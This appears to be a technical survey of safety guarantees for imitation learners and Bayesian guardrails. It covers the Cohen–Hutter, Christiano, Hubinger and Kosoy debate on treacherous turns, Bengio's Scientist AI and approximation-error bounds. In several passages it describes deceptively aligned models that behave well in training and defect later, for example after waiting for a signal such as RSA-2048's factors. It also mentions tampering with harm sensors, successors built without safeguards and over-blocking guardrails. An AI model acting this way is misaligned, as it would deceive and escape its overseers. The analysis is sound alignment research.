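Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator will probably not take control of humanity and then let it die out, because it will probably imitate humans well. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Taking control and allowing extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.

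Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. Three of them concern the hypotheses a predictor might favour, so they would be a worry even for an exact Bayes mixture.

- **The Cartesian Demon Argument**, from Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that a predictor with a rich enough class will include hypotheses in which intelligent beings produce the data. These beings could behave like the human demonstrator for a long time, then insert a well-timed error that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds. A hypothesis that samples directly from that range, with no beings in it, explains the same data and is simpler.
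- **The Simplicity of Optimality Argument**, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" may be a simpler description of some human actions than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data. No human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of achieving X, and a model that switches from human to optimal behaviour in a few contexts is more complicated than one that doesn't switch.
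- **The Character Destiny Argument**, from a story by Gwern Branwen, has a network continue its text as if it were a superintelligent character. Cohen and Hutter reply that the network would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover in outline but does not know a plan that would work.

The reply to Christiano matters most for the theorems, because a bound on total error does not limit when an error occurs. Suppose the simpler hypothesis and the one with the beings fit the data equally well until the error. The ratio of their posterior weights then stays at its initial value, so the hypothesis with the beings can add no more probability to the bad action than its share of the weight. The reply depends on how small this share is. Cohen and Hutter argue that the hypothesis with the beings is much more complex, but they do not say by how much.

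The other three arguments concern computations inside the predictor.

- **The Attention Director Argument**, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about. A subroutine that makes these decisions in order to predict accurately might seize control of the world's resources for the purpose. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever had effects inside the computation, so the simplest model of their consequences ends there too.
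- **The Rational Subroutine Argument**, also from Yudkowsky, is that imitating human planners requires an ability to plan, which could then be turned against people. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. An imitator would run it on the human's goals and actions, and computing a plan does not carry it out.
- **The Deceptive Alignment Argument**, which they adapt from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that training might produce a subagent with a goal of its own. It would imitate well during training to protect its parameters, and pursue the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in training requires it to model a world that continues after the next parameter update. Its only useful work would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant could do that job equally well, so they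 expect gradient updates to wear the subagent away.

Only the last reply depends on how gradient descent changes a network, and Cohen and Hutter say it is not conclusive. The argument is harder to make when the imitating part and the subagent share parameters, and Cohen and Hutter put more trust in arguments that do not depend on the architecture. None of the replies applies the theorems from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to a trained network, although Cohen and Hutter also worked on those theorems.

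The conclusion therefore depends on the phrase "sufficiently advanced", which Cohen and Hutter apply to the learning algorithm without tying it to any loss or test. If the phrase means that the system imitates humans well in every situation that matters, the conclusion follows easily, but a guarantee was supposed to establish that. If it means only that the system has a very low log loss, the conclusion needs more argument. Suppose an imitator matches human writers perfectly, except that one time in a million it produces a document that no human would write. An observer could easily recognize such a document, but the imitator's loss on human documents would be only about 1.4 millionths of a bit per document higher than a perfect imitator's.

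The premise about human history also has a problem. No human has ever had total control over humanity, so the training data contain no example of what a person would do with it. An imitator that gained such control would have to extrapolate, and the argument then depends on the claim that few people would accept extinction. That claim is plausible, but it does not cover lesser harms.

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators and contrast these with agents that plan over the long term, which they think regulators should restrict. Cohen and colleagues point out that the leading language models combine reinforcement learning with a predictive base model, so these models fall between imitators and long-term planners.

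### From the best predictor to a trained network

The loss decomposition identifies the target of training, but the guarantees carry over only if the trained network is close to that target. Getting close requires enough capacity to represent the mixture, an optimizer that finds it, enough data, and human text that resembles draws from a fixed prior.

Capacity and optimization are hard to separate in practice. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks of similar size to memorize 16 pairs of symbols and then, given one symbol, recall its partner. A transformer answered every question correctly, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance. Both had the same loss function and the same kind of data, so the Bayes mixture was the optimum for both. The LSTM may have lacked the capacity to represent the solution, or training may have failed to find it,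 and the experiment does not show which.

With human text, a low loss does not show how large the gap is, because nobody knows the entropy of the mixture. Comparing two models gives a lower bound on the gap. If a new model's loss is 0.1 bits per token lower than an old model's on text from the training distribution, the old model's gap is at least 0.1 bits per token. Over a thousand tokens, that is at least 100 bits, five times the 20-bit cap for the one-in-a-million writer.

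The amount of data matters because training minimizes the loss on a finite sample. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the predictor with the lowest loss on a sample reproduces the sample's frequencies. With five forms per clerk, there are only 32 possible records, so the frequencies from many thousands of clerks are close to the mixture. With a thousand forms per clerk, almost every record is unique, and a predictor that fit the sample perfectly would give almost every new record a probability of zero. Documents are like the long records, so unlimited capacity and perfect optimization would ruin the predictor unless the data were unlimited too. Real networks avoid this because their architecture and training favour some functions over others, a preference that the decomposition does not describe.

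The last condition is that training documents are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Writers quote and answer one another, and developers filter the text and choose how much of each kind to include. The result can still be treated as a sample from some overall distribution, but the bounds also need the weight w of the particular demonstrator. Genewein and colleagues say it is still unclear how to define a "task" for text from the internet. Without such a definition, nobody can say which demonstrators the mixture contains or how much weight each one has. They add that a network may depart from the exact mixture by any amount on inputs outside the training distribution.

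Even a network that matched the mixture exactly would make errors when it acts. The cautious imitator updates its weights only on the demonstrator's choices, but a pretrained network treats its own output as the demonstrator's. Suppose a network that matches the mixture over clerks takes over from a new clerk before seeing any of their choices, and happens to send the first two forms to desk A. It will then send the third to A with probability 0.653 instead of 0.5, although it has learned nothing about the clerk. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions. They report that Ortega has proved a finite bound on the total divergence from the target behaviour for a predictor that treats its own actions as choices instead of evidence, but no experiment has yet tested the proposal.

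## The view that gradient descent loses the guarantees

Cohen announced the proofs in February 2021 in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with an aim of its own. Such a model could predict well for a long time and then make one wrong prediction when doing so would most advance that aim. Commenters on the post call this a treacherous turn. Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and other AI safety researchers doubted that the solution would work for the systems people actually train.

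Their objections make three different claims, which the thread often mixes:

- The prior may give treacherous hypotheses far more weight than the honest one.
- Gradient descent may not search through hypotheses as a Bayesian would.
- A trained network may hold only one hypothesis, with nothing to check it against.

A bad prior would trouble even an exact Bayesian imitator. The other two claims concern only the practical substitutes for one.

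### What a bad prior costs

Christiano's main worry was the number of queries. He constructed a case of N equally weighted hypotheses in which the number of queries grows like 1/w. For a model of a human, he guessed that w is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make 1/w a number with at least about thirty trillion digits.

Cohen's reply that real observations would keep the growth logarithmic applied to a first phase. Christiano's figure still implies 10¹⁴ halvings in that case, although a single paragraph of text can rule out far more than half of the hypotheses. If that phase ends, all the leading hypotheses can predict well, and the wrong ones make errors deliberately. Cohen argued that the weight of the true hypothesis then depends on the ratio of honest to treacherous prior weight, and no longer on w itself.

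Cohen also expected many treacherous hypotheses to choose the same few important moments, so that one query would expose many of them. Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid moments when a query was likely. He pointed out that none of this is in the theorem, so a useful proof would have to include it. Cohen agreed, and thought that formalizing the argument might amount to restating it in symbols as an extra assumption.

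Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, sketched a query rule that makes the dependence on this ratio explicit. It covers two actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The imitator discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. It takes the action with the larger total if the other total is zero or if the two differ by more than m, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses. Otherwise, it queries.

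The rule is safe if the non-malign hypotheses are safe when they predict together, because malign hypotheses with a total weight of m cannot reverse a lead larger than m. Kosoy counted the queries as follows. A query happens only when the two totals are nearly equal, so while the surviving weight is much larger than m, each answer removes about half of it. This can happen about log₂(1/m) times. After that, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, and each has a weight of at least w, so about m/w more queries are possible. The total is roughly

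log₂(1/m) + m/w.

With w = 2⁻³⁰ and m = 2⁻²⁰, that is 20 + 1,024 queries, while an imitator that queries at every disagreement could need about a billion. The rule does not help in Christiano's example, where every hypothesis but one is malign, so m is almost 1 and m/w is again about N.

Christiano accepted that this settles the count for demonstrators who never act at random, and expected a count of roughly (m/w)² for those who do. But he saw a significant probability that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make either count impractically large. If specifying a model takes a trillion bits, a hundred-bit difference between the honest model and a treacherous one would not be surprising.

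Cohen thought the honest model was probably shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that predicts the demonstrator should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that parts are not always simpler, because a short program can write out a long program and then run it. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need the cautious algorithm, because the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would already be honest. Cohen worked on inner alignment as a hedge against being wrong about this.

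Cohen and Hutter (2025) develop Cohen's side of this argument. They reply to Christiano that a hypothesis without the intelligent beings explains the same data more simply, and they add two points. First, any explanation of the data has to specify where in the world the data come from, and the beings have to pick out that place too, so including them saves no bits on location. Second, if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own world. Kosoy made an argument like the second in the 2021 thread and then withdrew it. But a hypothesis in which someone is attacking the AI also explains why the AI is in a position worth attacking, and this could save many of the bits that an ordinary hypothesis uses to specify location. Neither side has an estimate of m/w that would settle the matter.

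A designer who finds the queries too burdensome may want to raise α, the caution parameter. Koen Holtman, another commenter, gave an example of the danger. Suppose there are ten billion equally likely policies and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then has room for ten thousand of them, so the chance that it includes the true policy is one in a million. If the true policy is left out and all the others turn treacherous at the same moment, the imitator follows them without a query. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes all ten billion, and the true policy's disagreement alone would force a query. Holtman accepted the safety claim for values of α this small. A bad prior can make the cautious imitator impractical, but the theorem that the true policy stays in the top set still holds as long as α is well below w.

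Even then, malign hypotheses have some influence, because any one of them can break the agreement and cause a query. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, thought this looked like the deal-breaker, and gave the example of a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre. A hypothesis that forces a query by predicting wrongly loses its weight once the demonstrator answers, so it has few chances to do this. But a driver who takes over mid-swerve will not drive like one who had control all along, which breaks the fairness condition of Theorems 4 and 5.

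### What gradient descent finds

Hubinger first objected that the post assumed the whole problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah corrected him, pointing out that in the paper Bayesian updating stands for the training process, and the trained models correspond to the hypotheses it weighs. Any of these hypotheses may have its own aims, and the algorithm limits what such a hypothesis can do. Hubinger withdrew the objection but still argued that most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

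Gradient descent is a local search, so it never compares parameter settings that are far apart. Hubinger expected developers to prefer it to weighing every hypothesis, however much computing power they have, because it uses that power more efficiently. Gradient descent returns the model that is easiest to find among those that perform well. If that model is deceptive, Hubinger wrote, it is "cold comfort" that a correct one exists elsewhere in the search space.

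Suppose two hypotheses remain, an honest one with a posterior weight of one third and a treacherous one with two thirds. They have agreed so far, but now the treacherous one predicts a harmful action that the honest one rules out. No action has the support of both, so the cautious imitator queries, and the answer eliminates the treacherous hypothesis. A learner that kept only the most probable hypothesis would take the harmful action. A learner that drew one hypothesis from the posterior would take it two times in three, as would an imitator that samples from the exact Bayes mixture. The cautious imitator's safety therefore depends on having the separate hypotheses available when they disagree.

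Hubinger used a toy model to argue that the easiest model to find may well be deceptive. In it, two agents each choose the action that best serves their goal, so their descriptions differ in length only because their goals do. The honest agent's goal has to spell out everything the designers want, but the deceptive agent can have almost any goal, including a very short one, because it will behave well during training as a means to that goal.

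This toy model fits agents better than imitators. Cohen and Hutter object that the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, from which the idea comes, takes its examples from reinforcement learning. They also expect training to gradually remove a hidden agent, because its only choice is whether to approve the imitating part's output, and one such choice could not steer updates to a very large number of parameters. If they are right, deceptive imitators are less likely. But their argument does not provide an error bound, and Cohen had said in the thread that neural networks are the harder case because they lack error bounds.

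Kosoy did not accept a sharp division between Bayesian updating and gradient descent. Kosoy argued that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that it learns from reasonably little data relative to some rich prior. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something approximately Bayesian, but did not think error bounds would follow. In experiments, repeated training runs reach functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which supports Kosoy's point, but each run still ends with one function.

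Kosoy also proposed training a network to be cautious. Developers would generate artificial environments from a simplicity prior and have the network either predict or query in each one. A query earns a reward of 0. A prediction that gives probability pᵢ to outcome i, when the true probability is qᵢ, earns

1 − (1 − b) · maxᵢ (pᵢ + c) / (qᵢ + c),

where b and c are small positive numbers. With b = 0.1, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. A prediction that doubles the probability of some outcome earns about −0.8, unless that outcome's probability is small compared with c. The network therefore does best by predicting only when it is confident that it isn't overestimating anything by more than about 11%. Kosoy thought the formula probably needed changes, but its purpose is close to that of the cautious imitator, which never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for an action by more than a known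 factor.

Since the environments are artificial, mistakes in them do no harm, and developers can measure how often the network fails. Kosoy estimated that n test environments, each lasting as long as the planned deployment, are enough to reduce the chance of failure to about 1/n. Hubinger replied that a deceptive network could wait for a signal that no test can imitate, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Kosoy answered that under realizability the real world is another draw from the prior that generated the tests, so the network cannot tell it from a test. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would have access to text from the internet and could use that text to work out whether it was still in training. By the end, Hubinger agreed that the difficulty for this proposal is realizability, and doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.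 The same assumption is a problem for the original theorems, so this part of the dispute is only partly about gradient descent.

### One network, one hypothesis

Christiano's other objection was about the computation needed to run the system. In Christiano's view, searching for a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Consulting m/w hypotheses would multiply the computation for every prediction by about m/w. With the weights from the query example, the system would run about a thousand networks to produce each action.

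Kosoy doubted that efficiency requires a single hypothesis, because a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm and has to consider at least two possibilities, the world it comes from and the world it is attacking. Christiano replied that nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, and that the malign hypothesis has an easier task because it only has to consider a short list of possibilities.

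In a different answer to Hubinger, Cohen argued that proposing and testing many hypotheses is a large part of human intelligence. Even following a conversation involves considering different things someone might have meant. An algorithm that stopped at the easiest model could therefore hardly do science at a human level. Hubinger replied that gradient descent doesn't need to do science itself, because it can find a network that does. This reply has held up well, since developers still train the most capable AI systems by gradient descent. Cohen then suggested that such a network would compare many models of the world within a single forward pass, including any that a human would think of.

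The work on amortized inference makes that plausible, but its being true would not restore the guarantee, because the separate hypotheses still do not appear in the network's output. The comparison also happens inside the model that training selected. If that model is treacherous, the comparison does not constrain it, because the model itself controls how the result is used.

The obvious remedy is to train several networks from different random starting points and query whenever they disagree, which Kosoy suggested as an approximation to the top set. Demski estimated that if one training run in ten produces a safe system, about ten networks are needed for a good chance of including a safe one, and if one run in ten thousand does, about ten thousand are needed. If the runs are independent and one in ten is safe, ten networks give a 65% chance of including a safe one, and a 99% chance requires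 44. Saving earlier versions of a single network would avoid the extra training runs, but those versions are closely related and would tend to share the same faults.

Separate runs may share faults too. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that larger networks may behave even more similarly. Demski thought that uncertainty about whether a training method produces safe systems is probably almost entirely shared between runs, so if one network is treacherous, the others probably are as well, and adding more hardly helps. Vlad Mikulik raised the same problem in the comments on Cohen's post. Under realizability, at least one leading hypothesis does not share the others' errors, but nothing ensures this for a collection of networks with the same architecture and training data. Mikulik still thought that such a collection would be safer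 than a single network.

Cohen agreed that the errors could be correlated and replied, "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory", explaining that this meant idealized Bayesian reasoning. The claim was no broader by 2025. In that year's version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which they call a "theoretical alternative".

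## The view that the guarantee must be built into the system

"Don't do anything I mightn't do" takes a third position, that ordinary training will not produce the guarantee but a system designed for caution could have one. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known supporter of this position. In a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he was already looking for quantitative guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. Later designs limit either how far a system departs from a demonstrator or how likely its actions are to cause harm.

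### Keeping a planner close to the cautious imitator

A planner chooses actions to obtain reward. Developers often limit its KL divergence from a pretrained imitator to keep its behaviour familiar. This limit can fail when the imitator is an ordinary Bayes mixture, but Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it works with the cautious imitator.

For each action a, let π(a) be the planner's probability, d(a) the demonstrator's, and c(a) the lowest in the top set. As before, c(a) is at most d(a) if the true policy is in that set. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

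Σ π(a) · log₂ (π(a) / c(a)) ≥ Σ π(a) · log₂ (π(a) / d(a)).

The proof consists of that one line. Its left side is the KL divergence from the planner to the cautious imitator, and its right side is the divergence from the planner to the demonstrator. A planner within b bits of the cautious imitator is therefore within b bits of the demonstrator. The imitator can be a poor predictor, as long as it errs by giving actions too little probability. By Theorem 2, the inequality holds at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.

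In the clerk example with α = 0.05, the lowest probabilities were 0.5 for desk A and 0.2 for desk B. A planner that doesn't ask for help gets closest to these numbers by choosing A five times in seven, with a divergence of 0.51 bits. If the clerk's true rate of choosing A is 0.8, the planner's divergence from the clerk is only 0.03 bits.

The protection depends on how small b is. Suppose the demonstrator would cause a certain accident with probability one in a million. A planner with a total budget of one bit can raise that probability to about 7%, and one with a tenth of a bit can raise it to almost 1%. Only an act that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible under every finite budget.

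Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal, because nobody knows a tractable way to approximate the cautious imitator. They think an ensemble of separately trained models may be a step in the right direction. Where catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior (the separate clusters of plausible hypotheses). Coverage matters more than the number of models because the proof requires that, for every action, at least one model gives a probability no higher than the demonstrator's.

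### A guardrail based on the most alarming plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to harm. Each of their hypotheses is a theory of the world that assigns a probability of harm to a proposed action. A guardrail turns these probabilities into an upper bound on the true probability and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate on the committee is never below the right member's, whereas a majority vote can miss a danger that only that member sees.

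When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Let this theory have weight u and harm probability h, and let the true theory have weight u* and harm probability h*. With enough data the true theory has the largest weight, so

u* · h ≥ u · h ≥ u* · h*,

and therefore h is at least h*. The theorem says that some finite amount of data is enough, but not how much.

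An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so the true theory may never have the largest weight. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the top set to prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is at least the true harm probability at every step. They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need the top set. It is the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by δ · w, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

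Suppose three theories started with equal prior weights and now have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under these theories, the probability of harm from an action is 1%, 20% and 90% respectively, so the posterior average is 15.6%. With α = 0.01, the top set contains all three theories, so the bound is 90% and holds with 97% confidence. At the same confidence, the weaker bound is 9, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

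These bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those the learner considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a learner that sees tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, such as that heads comes up 30% of the time and that it comes up 70% of the time. The weight on each theory swings between almost 0 and almost 1 forever.

The top set also offers some protection against tampering. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when the instruments record harm. The two theories make the same predictions while the instruments work, so no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the top set is very likely to contain both. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

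Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features increase the reward. An agent plays for up to 25 rounds and favours the arms that it expects to give high rewards. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

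A guardrail with access to the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when it allowed only very small risks. When it allowed risks of up to 10% per round, explosions were common, since taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion 93% of the time. The top-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left little reward. With α near 1, it blocked very little and usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true harm probability was one half. At intermediate values, its results were similar to those of a guardrail that used the posterior average. The theorem applies only when α is below the true list's prior weight of 1/1,024, a range in which the guardrail blocked almost every action.

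The paper ends with six open problems, one of which is how to limit this overcaution. Another is that a complete theory of the world is too large to work with, so a practical guardrail would need bounds for partial explanations. Developers also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability. A learned estimator will make errors, and an agent might learn to find actions that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. The remaining two problems are the computational ones of estimating the posterior and searching it for a cautious theory.

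### Learning to sample theories

For both computational problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference, using a network that learns to sample from the posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks whether good estimates of this kind could yield quantitative guarantees.

One method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes and effects. Training adjusts the probabilities of the steps until the network produces each finished object with probability proportional to its score. To sample from a posterior, developers set each hypothesis's score to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. For the clerk, after AABAA, the three hypotheses have scores of 0.00032, 0.0156 and 0.0205, in the same proportions as their posterior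 weights. Developers can compute the score of any single hypothesis without summing the scores of all the others, the step that makes exact inference intractable.

Sampling from the posterior is a poor way to find unlikely hypotheses, however. In the travel agency simulation, the policy that set the lowest probability had about a four-millionth of the posterior weight, so a perfect sampler would need about four million draws to find it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the top set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest sampling at a low temperature, which concentrates the draws on the highest scores. If the score also includes the probability of harm, the sampler directly favors plausible theories that predict harm.

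Even then, the sampler is a neural network trained by gradient descent. If it never produces a certain theory, the omission can't be detected from the bound. So even with caution built into the system, the guarantee still depends on how a trained network behaves, though that network is now the sampler rather than the imitator.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI. LawZero says the system is inspired by an ideal scientist who understands the world but has no preference about what happens in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. Its main component is a network called the Predictor, which estimates the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

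The Predictor is designed not to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning to imitate people can teach a network human drives such as self-preservation, so they want to rewrite the data before training. If an engineer posts "the bridge is safe", the rewritten data record only that the engineer posted these words on a certain date. A second component, the Explainer, is an amortized sampler of partial explanations. It proposes statements that might account for the post, and these must include the statement that the bridge is safe. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the proposals, and the system can average over the proposals to reach an answer.

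Training uses a fixed data set and does not reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Ordinary pretraining on fixed text has much the same property, while reinforcement learning from human ratings does not. When someone uses the system, a guardrail first uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely harm would be if the system answered than if it abstained. If the difference is too large, the system withholds the answer.

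Under the safety theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C · R. To define R, all possible Predictors are sorted into bands by training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

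The argument depends on the sizes of C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that all get past the guardrail. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards harm. Hubinger worries that the easiest model to find may be a deceptive one, in which case C could be enormous. Consequence invariance does not rule this out, because training could favour a deceptive model for being easy to find, whatever its effects. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental preferences of this kind and argue that they are small, but do not measure them.

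The guardrail also gives up some of the earlier caution because it relies on the Predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which in the example of the three theories would be 15.6% rather than 90%. The guarantee is therefore relative to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computation, adversarial queries, and agents built on top of the Predictor. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics could be used to build an agent with guarantees.

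Scientist AI is still at an early stage. The July 2026 paper sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm. That month NVIDIA donated computing to LawZero for training and evaluating "core components of the Scientist AI at scale". In September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero was still building the system in November.

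### Asking for help, refusing to act and the human ceiling

Uncertainty uses up a planner's budget even when its behaviour is harmless. In the clerk example, handling a form without help uses at least 0.51 bits, so a total budget of 4 bits covers at most seven forms. This amount stays the same until the clerk answers a query, because the imitator does not learn from the planner's own choices. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the planner refuse to choose an action, and ideally a human then takes over. They acknowledge that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. If no human is available, refusing is safe only where doing nothing is safe.

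The limit also restricts how far a planner can surpass its demonstrator. With a limit of 20 bits, the planner can reliably do something that the demonstrator would manage once in a million attempts. This could be much better than the demonstrator's usual work, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance". But the planner cannot use a strategy that no human would ever try, however good it is. Scientist AI avoids this restriction because it does not imitate anyone, but it also has no demonstrator whose conduct could limit its own.

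Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the human but don't use a learned model of what the human would do. Their agent maximizes expected reward under a Bayes mixture over possible environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture also allows for a reward of −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and risks a large loss. Whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor, who can be a person or a trusted AI system, chooses the action. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from its example, but does so less often over time.

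Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove a safety guarantee for any event that a program of K bits can recognize. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant, the agent's own choices never cause the event before a mentor has caused it. This guarantee is relevant to imitation when the mentors themselves have short programs, because "an action that no mentor would ever take" is then a simple event too, so the agent never takes such an action.

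Human mentors do not have short programs, though, and covering an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The bound on how many times the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L, so every extra bit doubles it. The agent is also incomputable, and it cannot distinguish harmful novelty from harmless novelty. An achievement beyond all its mentors counts as an unprecedented event, so a large enough L rules it out. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that even with a watchful mentor, the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

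## What a small approximation error does to the bounds

Neural-network imitators and guardrails only approximate the Bayesian calculations behind their proofs, so their safety depends on how much a small error weakens the bounds. Li and Teng answered this question for prediction in October 2026. They consider any predictor ρ whose approximation gap from the Bayes mixture ξ is at most η bits. If the gap is 0.001 bits, a network's average loss per training document is 0.001 bits higher than that of the best possible predictor.

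### One demonstrator's share of the gap

Suppose the true demonstrator has prior weight w. By Theorem 1 of Li and Teng,

total expected squared error ≤ 1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The bound for the exact mixture already contains the first term, apart from the constant. The new term, η/w, arises because η weights each source by how common it is in the training data. By dominance, the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that the demonstrator gives it, so no history is more than 1/w times as common in the demonstrator's behaviour as in the training data. The squared differences between ρ's predictions and the mixture's add up to at most (ln 2) · η on the training data, and therefore to at most (ln 2) · η/w on the demonstrator's own data.

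The mixture's own errors against the demonstrator add up to at most (ln 2) · log₂(1/w). The square roots of such totals obey the triangle inequality, as distances do, which gives a slightly tighter bound for the examples below:

total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))².

| Total squared error | w = 2⁻²⁰ | w = 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture, upper bound | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| Gap of 0.001 bits, upper bound from Theorem 1 | 1,172 | 1.2 billion |
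| Gap of 0.001 bits, upper bound from the triangle inequality | 941 | 762 million |
| Gap of 0.001 bits, error that a bad predictor can reach | 524 | 550 million |

Going from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁴⁰ doubles the exact mixture's bound and multiplies the approximate predictor's by about a million.

### A predictor with a tiny gap and a large error

The bottom row of the table comes from a construction that Li and Teng use to show that no better proof could remove the term η/w. Suppose one clerk in 2²⁰ works from a private list that fixes every choice in advance. After enough forms, the opening of the list is so distinctive that the mixture gives it a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, nearly all of it on account of this clerk. Now build a predictor as follows:

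1. Use the exact mixture until a record begins with the opening of the list.
2. For the next 1,048 forms, as long as the record keeps following the list, give each desk a probability of one half.
3. Then return to the exact mixture.

Only about one training record in 2²⁰ reaches step 2. Replacing a prediction about two desks with one half adds at most one bit of KL divergence per form, so the total added is at most 1,048 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.001 bits. But for the clerk with the list, every choice is certain, so a prediction of one half has a squared error of 0.25 for each of the two desks, which adds up to 524 over 1,048 forms. The exact mixture would have recognized the list by then and made almost no errors.

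The predictor could also be confidently wrong instead of undecided. If it gives the wrong desk a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence at that step is 6.6 bits, but weighting by the record's small probability reduces this to about six millionths of a bit. A gap of 0.001 bits allows 157 such mistakes in a row.

Theorem 3 extends the construction to the mixture over all computable hypotheses. Li and Teng consider demonstrators that produce m ones, a zero, then m bits that no program shorter than m bits can generate, and then zeros forever. The mixture gives the opening of such a sequence a probability within a constant factor of the demonstrator's own weight, so other hypotheses add at most a constant multiple of that weight. For infinitely many demonstrators, the worst predictor with a gap of η therefore has a total error of order K + η · 2ᴷ, where K is the length of the demonstrator's shortest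 program. A small η alone cannot rule out such a predictor, though the theorem does not show that gradient descent finds one.

### Why the average hides this

By Theorem 4, replacing the mixture with ρ raises the total squared error, averaged over the prior, by at most (ln 2) · η, which is only 0.0007 for a gap η of 0.001 bits. The proof uses the fact that ρ's average error exactly equals the mixture's average error plus the total squared difference between ρ and the mixture on training sequences. This holds because the mixture's prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, and the mean squared distance from a set of points to any target equals their mean squared distance from their own average plus the squared distance from that average to the target.

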